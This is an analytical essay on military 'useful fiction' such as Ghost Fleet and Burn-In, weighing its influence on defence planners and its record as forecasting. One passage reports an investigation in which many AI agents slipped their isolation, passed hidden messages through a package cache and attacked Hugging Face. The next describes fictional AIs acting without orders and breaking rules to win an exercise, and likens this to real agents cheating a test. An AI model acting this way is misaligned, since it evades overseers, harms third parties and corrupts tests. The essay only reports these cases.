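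Daniel and Musgrave offer a theory of how fiction could shape beliefs and illustrate it with examples such as Tom Clancy's novels. They did not test it by giving some officers a story and others a briefing paper and comparing the results. Their remark about *Ghost Fleet*, which they qualify with "may", is a reasonable guess about a book that many officers had read, and Cole and Singer rely on it too heavily.

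Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018) used a survey experiment to study American attitudes to "killer robots", or fully autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already worry about armed machines may simply choose to watch more of these films. The respondents were also members of the public thinking about Hollywood films, not defence planners reading a researched story with endnotes. But if the films did change minds, planners should be uneasy as well as hopeful. The filmmakers did not have to follow a no-vaporware rule, so fiction would be able to persuade people whether or not anyone had done the research.

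Science fiction may also have shaped space policy. In *The Wrath of Khong*, a historical study, Slaughter argues that pulp science fiction helped early American policymakers decide what kind of situation they faced in space and what to do about it. For example, they could think of space as a frontier, which suggests that somebody ought to settle and defend it. Wendy Whitman Cobb argues that science fiction has led the public and many leaders to expect a Space Force quite different from the one the country needs now. William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, urged the service to adopt naval ranks because the public was used to heroes who had them.

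Neither Daniel and Musgrave nor Young and Carpenter tested useful fiction itself, though a test would not be difficult. A staff college could randomly assign officers to read either a story or a plain report containing the same research. A month later, it could ask both groups what they remembered and which programmes they would fund. Both versions could also include a false assumption, to see which readers noticed it. A story that officers remembered better but questioned less would have both benefits and risks for the organisation that paid for it.

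### Gadgets and warnings

Will Slocombe, a scholar of science fiction who has worked with the armed forces, argues in The Conversation that officials who decide on future weapons take the wrong things from the genre. They notice the exoskeletons, he writes, and overlook how the stories portray the people who will live with them. He quotes the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Slocombe's example is a report by British and German defence planners on human augmentation, the use of technology to improve bodies and minds. The report treats the human being as a platform to optimise, whereas novelists have long associated such improvements with new inequalities and conflicts. Slocombe asks what happens when employees bring their own enhancements to work, or when a black market sells them cheaply.

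Slocombe complains that armies' reports are not "science fictional enough", but he does not ask armies to stop using fiction. His criticism still annoyed Andrew Liptak, whose journalism on the subject he had cited. Liptak replied in *The role of the military's science fiction* that "the opposite is true", and described *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In* as books that combine real trends with a story to draw attention to worrying futures.

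The stories mostly support Liptak. *Burn-In* is about unemployment at least as much as robots, and "Automated Valor" shows how an AI commander could manipulate a soldier who depends on it for citizenship. But Slocombe's complaint is about readers, and planners may not act on a story's warnings. The NATO editors asked about lethal autonomous systems without asking whether to deploy them at all, which is an example of the habit he describes. The dispute will remain open until somebody records what planning groups discuss and leave out after reading these stories.

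### Making a future attractive

Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a professor of comparative literature, has a deeper objection to the military use of imagination. In *Martial Aesthetics* (Engberg-Pedersen 2023), he begins with a Marine named Watson, who dies in a computer simulation of combat and pushes himself away from the console with an annoyed sigh. He argues that armed forces have borrowed the methods and language of art in a way that hides suffering and makes organised violence look noble. *The Best of All Possible Wars* (Engberg-Pedersen 2023) discusses commanders' promise that soldiers will fight "25 bloodless battles" in simulators before their first real one. It argues that by then the war will seem like a repetition of something the army has already designed and rehearsed, and it will be hard to see that it could unfold differently.

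He criticises simulators and "military design", a school of planning that compares officers to artists, and does not discuss Cole and Singer. The charge that art hides suffering fits their work only loosely. Their rules call for fog and friction, and they insist that a story in which everything goes to plan and the good guys win is not useful. The British marines' battle in "A Glimmer of Hope" involves bloodshed.

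The charge about designed futures fits better, at least for *Operation LOCK-IN*, because by the end of Singer's briefing on the story it had become something close to a proposal. He titled the last part "Turning Fiction Into Reality" and invited his audience to consider how the imagined future "might become the mission SOCOM is called to execute".

The proposal flatters its client, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which asked for the scenario. Singer's slides say at least five times that only special operations forces could carry out the mission, and they call the command's mix of strengths "irreplaceable". This may be true, but the authors set out to design a mission that only SOCOM could perform, so the story cannot be evidence that the country needs SOCOM for it. A planner in another service might have asked whether submarines, sanctions or diplomacy could deter China at less risk,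 but nobody had commissioned a story about those options.

Other projects have the same difficulty. For the US Air Force, Useful Fiction turned the chief of staff's goals into "artifacts of what success might look like", including a speech for the service's hundredth anniversary and a future recruiting poster. "Eye for a Storm" showed what the Australian strategy would achieve if it succeeded. These are reasonable ways to explain a plan to the people who must carry it out, but they are hard to reconcile with Cole and Singer's rule against stories in which everything goes to plan. The no-vaporware rule does not solve this problem, because it covers the technology and not the client's strategy.

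Commissioned fiction can be unflattering. Dstl paid for "The AI of Beresford Bridge", in which the British Army's modernised force loses its own exercise to a piece of software. The client matters, because a research laboratory has less to lose from an embarrassing story than a command defending its budget. Any organisation that wants more than publicity could ask for a second story in which its preferred plan fails for a believable reason.

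Rivals also read these books. Singer and Cole recall that a Chinese officer, reviewing *Ghost Fleet* for a military college, saw it as an attempt to justify an American build-up for starting a war with China. They reply that this cannot have been their message, because the war in the novel neither starts nor ends well for the United States.

Cole and Singer's answer deals with only half of the charge. A novel in which China attacks first and American forces suffer terribly is unlikely to encourage Americans to start a war. It could easily encourage them to prepare for one, though, and Cole and Singer wanted American planners to take the possibility seriously. They also count the Navy's new ships among the book's effects. A Chinese officer who read that claim would have some reason to think that the novel had contributed to a build-up, even though the evidence for the claim is weak.

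## How well does useful fiction foresee the future?

Cole and Singer have said different things about whether their stories predict the future. When Defense One launched their column in February 2026, Singer said that "these stories are not predictions", but the same announcement described the column as fiction fused with "research and forecasting". In 2020 they had written that FICINT can in some circumstances be "an act of prediction". They were also "confident in that projection" of AI and robotics in *Burn-In*, because every mention of these technologies had a citation. They keep track of what they call "Ghost Fleet moments", real events that resemble something in the novel.

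Writers who don't claim to predict the future can still enjoy getting it right. But if their correct guesses become a reason to trust their next story, someone should count the wrong ones too. Jacobsen notes that a novelist who gets the future badly wrong can say it was just fiction. He thinks novelists who hope to influence national security should accept more accountability than that.

### Scoring *Ghost Fleet*

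The novel was most accurate about the general direction of events, though the war it depicts has not happened. In 2015 the US National Security Strategy still welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China", whereas American defence planning now usually starts from rivalry with China. Cole and Singer deserve credit for anticipating this change, but they were not alone, since President Obama had announced a turn towards Asia in 2011.

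The novel was also right about weak supply chains and computer networks. Singer and Cole point to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns, as signs that American networks are still badly exposed. Neither campaign crippled a fleet, as the Directorate's infected microchips do in the novel, but both make the danger harder to dismiss. Singer and Cole's endnotes show that they had found this weakness in published research. They noticed an existing danger that others were neglecting, which is useful but easier than seeing ten years ahead.

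Much the same is true of drones. *Ghost Fleet* has drone swarms and unmanned underwater craft, and armed forces now use far more drones, with more autonomy, than they did when the book came out in 2015. Engineers were already working on such machines at the time. The no-vaporware rule almost guarantees some correct predictions of this kind, because some technologies in development will always reach the market or the battlefield.

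The politics have fared worse. The Chinese Communist Party still governs China, and nobody has invaded Hawaii, an idea that Jacobsen calls "outlandish". A novel has no deadline, so neither event is strictly a miss. But their absence after eleven years counts against the book as a guide to the future, and the plot depends on them much more than on any particular drone.

The railgun is the oddest case, because Singer and Cole list the end of the Navy's programme among their "Ghost Fleet moments", saying that the Navy retired it too early. A weapon abandoned too soon fits the novel, which is partly about a navy that has to bring back ships it had put away. But in the novel the gun works, goes to sea and decides the battle for Hawaii, whereas the real Navy gave up on it. That makes it a miss as a technology forecast, even if the Navy later changes its mind. The claim that the Navy retired it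 too early can't count as a hit either, because it is an opinion about a war that nobody has fought.

The pair's other examples are the closer military ties between China and Russia and "an eccentric space-obsessed billionaire" who inserts himself into national security. They admit that they had little room for information warfare and political division inside the United States, beyond a few scenes and some isolationist politicians willing to accept defeat. They say they would give both subjects far more space today.

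### Why hits alone cannot measure accuracy

A proper score needs forecasts with dates and probabilities, and it must include the failures. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, which is close to perfect. If it does not happen, the score is 1.62, and the worst possible score is 2. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.5 every time, so a forecaster has to score below 0.5 to show any knowledge.

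*Ghost Fleet* gives no probabilities to put into this formula. Nobody can tell whether Cole and Singer thought the fall of the Communist Party had a 2% chance or a 40% chance. There is also no agreed list of the novel's claims. A long thriller contains hundreds of details about the future, so a reader who looks for matches ten years later will find some, no matter how the book was written.

When a prediction has no deadline, its failure is easy to excuse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting political experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to LeCompte's review of the book, he found that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they were right but had the timing wrong. They also remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been. Novelists are presumably no better than political scientists at judging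 their own predictions.

Cole and Singer also suggest that a story's usefulness may lie in what it prevents. That is a sensible hope for a warning, but it means that no outcome can count against the author's foresight. *Ghost Fleet* would get credit for foreseeing a Chinese attack on American satellites if one happened, and might get credit for helping to prevent it if none did.

Long-range judgements can still be scored. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored in 2022 and 2023 the forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. They could do this because the experts had given numerical probabilities. Cole and Singer could have done the same in an appendix in 2015, for example by giving the probability that a US warship would carry a working railgun by the end of 2025.

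### The missing reasons for war

Jacobsen is more interested in whether a novel's war makes sense than in how many of its predictions come true. His 2023 review compares *Ghost Fleet* with two later novels about a war between the United States and China: *2034*, by the retired admiral James Stavridis and the novelist Elliot Ackerman, and *White Sun War*, by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan. He concludes that none of the three gives the war a sensible strategic logic. He attributes this to the nature of such a war rather than to the novelists' imaginations. He thinks it would be a catastrophe with no clear end, so a novelist who wants a clear ending has to force the plot. In *2034* another country intervenes to stop the fighting, and in *White Sun War* the Americans win a decisive battle with extraordinary technology they have been holding back.

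Jacobsen thinks *Ghost Fleet* is particularly weak on strategy. By inventing the Directorate, Singer and Cole avoided having to work out what the Communist Party wants and what limits it accepts. The economic dependence of the United States and China on each other hardly matters in the novel once the fighting starts, and the risk of nuclear escalation is "nearly absent", although Jacobsen thinks it would overshadow any real war.

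Leaving out the risk of nuclear war is a more serious failure of foresight than a wrong guess about the railgun, because it affects every later event. An American president who had lost Hawaii and much of the Pacific fleet would have to consider using nuclear weapons, and China's leaders would know that before they attacked. That risk might deter them from launching the surprise attack, and without it there would be no occupation or railgun battle.

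Jacobsen also complains that cyber weapons and autonomous machines have a "magical quality" in all three novels, achieving far more than real systems could in the near future. AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote that in 2023, so his doubts about what real systems could do are less convincing now. His objection to the magical quality is stronger, because a weapon that works whenever the plot requires it is a poor guide to war, however capable the software becomes, and it breaks Cole and Singer's own rule about friction.

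In their 2025 interview, Singer and Cole said that an unnamed American military professor had called them techno-optimists who thought technology would decide future wars at the expense of the human side. They said he had misread the book, whose point was that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. They are just as sceptical about AI, and criticised enthusiasts who promise that it will lift the fog of war.

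The novel's opening supports them. America's most advanced weapons fail because of the chips inside them, and Marines have to carry on the fight as insurgents. The ending supports the professor, because a shot from the railgun seems to finish the war. Jacobsen calls this a textbook portrayal of the American way of war, in which superior technology wins a battle and everyone expects strategic success to follow. Cole and Singer distrust the technology that America already depends on but put a good deal of faith in the railgun, which it had yet to finish, so a reader could easily conclude that the Navy's only mistake was buying the wrong equipment.

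### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Even a plot with a sound strategy and skilled writers would probably not come true, because every step in it would have to happen. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). If each step has a 50% chance, the whole story has less than a 2% chance.

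In *Ghost Fleet* the six steps might be the fall of the Communist Party, the discovery of the energy reserves, the decision to attack, the loss of the American satellites, the occupation of Hawaii and an American recovery without nuclear war. Few analysts in 2015 would have given even the first an 80% chance.

Two events together can never be more likely than either one alone, but people often judge them to be when one event seems to explain the other. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47%.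 Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate when it should have lowered it, because a suspension could have happened for many other reasons.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among students, who rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. None of these people saw both versions of their question. The essay *Burdensome Details* points out that people may correct the mistake when they see the two versions side by side, but that this does not fix the habit in general. Readers of a novel see only the detailed version. They get the invasion with the infected microchips, the frightened sailors and the endnotes, but no discussion of how likely an invasion is.

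The endnotes may lead readers to overestimate how likely the story is. They document its individual parts, not the sequence of events that connects them, but a reader who checks several and finds them accurate will trust the rest a little more. The admiral in the Tank who heard about the endnote from a colleague was right to promise to look into the weakness, but the endnote was not evidence that China would attack Hawaii.

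In Tetlock's experiments, as LeCompte summarises them, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and the effect was stronger in experts than in educated amateurs. It was also stronger for scenarios about change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. When people imagined and judged several alternative futures, the probabilities they gave could add up to much more than 100%, although only one of the futures could happen.

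The people most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who consider many points of view and change their minds readily. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that scenario exercises left the hedgehogs' accuracy unchanged because they dismissed any scenario that did not fit their theory. The foxes took the scenarios seriously, and their forecasts got worse. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, but if that evidence is right, useful fiction may do the most harm to the forecasts of the open-minded officers who get the most out of reading it.

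A later, larger experiment was more encouraging. Mellers and colleagues competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and in the first year they randomly assigned their volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training improved accuracy, though probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, the average Brier score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

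The two findings are compatible because this course, unlike *Ghost Fleet*, not only had people imagine futures but also warned them against the errors Tetlock had found. Those errors were predicting too much change and giving alternative outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### The no-vaporware rule and AI

The no-vaporware rule keeps out weapons with no basis in real technology. It works well for equipment, because a writer can look up whether anyone is building a railgun or augmented-reality glasses. It is harder to apply to AI, because the important question is often how capable a system will become, and a writer can't cite a paper documenting an ability that no system has yet shown.

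The rule, if read strictly, excludes sudden jumps in capability, which may be the developments planners most need to think about. Grounded Curiosity's *Getting the Future Wrong*, an essay on science fiction and planning, warns that writers who rely on current scientific fact may miss "the odd and dangerous future lurking around the corner". A loose reading excludes almost nothing, because several companies openly say they are trying to build AI that surpasses people at most kinds of work, and a writer could call even that "in development". Cole and Singer do not say which reading they intend.

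A case from July 2026 shows another limit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documented how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They left their messages in the cache of an ordinary store of software packages, a technology a writer could have cited years earlier. The surprise was what so many agents did together, and a rule about technology doesn't help a writer foresee that.

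Two of the stories come fairly close. In "Automated Valor" the AI commander sets off to rescue another AI without waiting for headquarters, and in "The AI of Beresford Bridge" the software breaks rules to win an exercise, much as the real agents were trying to cheat a test. But each story is about a single AI in command, whereas the danger in July came from a large number of agents. Judging the whole genre fairly would require searching all of it, including the work that clients have kept private.

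The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has handled the same uncertainty differently. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is also a detailed story about the near future, and the conjunction problem applies to it just as much. But the group followed the story with dated forecasts, which it revises in public. The forecasts may still be wrong, but readers can see when the group's members have changed their minds and by how much, and in time they will be able to check the dates. A reader of *Burn-In*, by contrast, has no way of knowing whether Cole and Singer still expect the future they were confident about in 2020.

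In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose breaking a scenario into clusters of short-term questions, each precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test, while a question about who will control a particular island on a particular date passes. Writers of useful fiction could adopt this practice without spoiling their stories. However, Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when they look three to five years ahead, and that a precise question may be too narrow to guide a decision. *Ghost Fleet* was set further in the future than that, so Singer and Cole had no reliable forecasting method available to them.

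### Unlikely stories and bad assumptions

The best defence of useful fiction is that a story can expose a bad assumption even if its plot is unlikely. Suppose the plot of *Ghost Fleet* had one chance in a thousand of coming true. A planner who reads it may still realise that a whole campaign depends on satellites that an enemy could disable. Losing those satellites in some war is at least as likely as losing them in the war the book describes, because there are many other ways to lose them. Each added detail makes the plot less likely as a forecast, so the fewer details a planner takes from the book, the more likely the remaining danger is.

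Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability. Slaughter likewise concludes that science fiction, despite its influence on early American space policy, did not help officials predict whether a policy would succeed.

Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a general theory of history were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently. A vivid story might get such experts to consider a future their theory rules out, although the hedgehogs in Tetlock's scenario exercises mostly refused to do so.

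This defence works better for many stories than for one bestseller. A Grounded Curiosity essay argues that "it is okay to get the future wrong" so long as planners do it "a hundred different ways", and warns that leaders can become so taken with one well-written future that they start planning for it. That is a reasonable worry, given how many officers *Ghost Fleet* reached. Those who read only that novel saw one war, started by China, in which nuclear weapons hardly matter. Officers who also read *2034* would have seen a similar crisis turn nuclear, and could have asked which of their plans would work in both.
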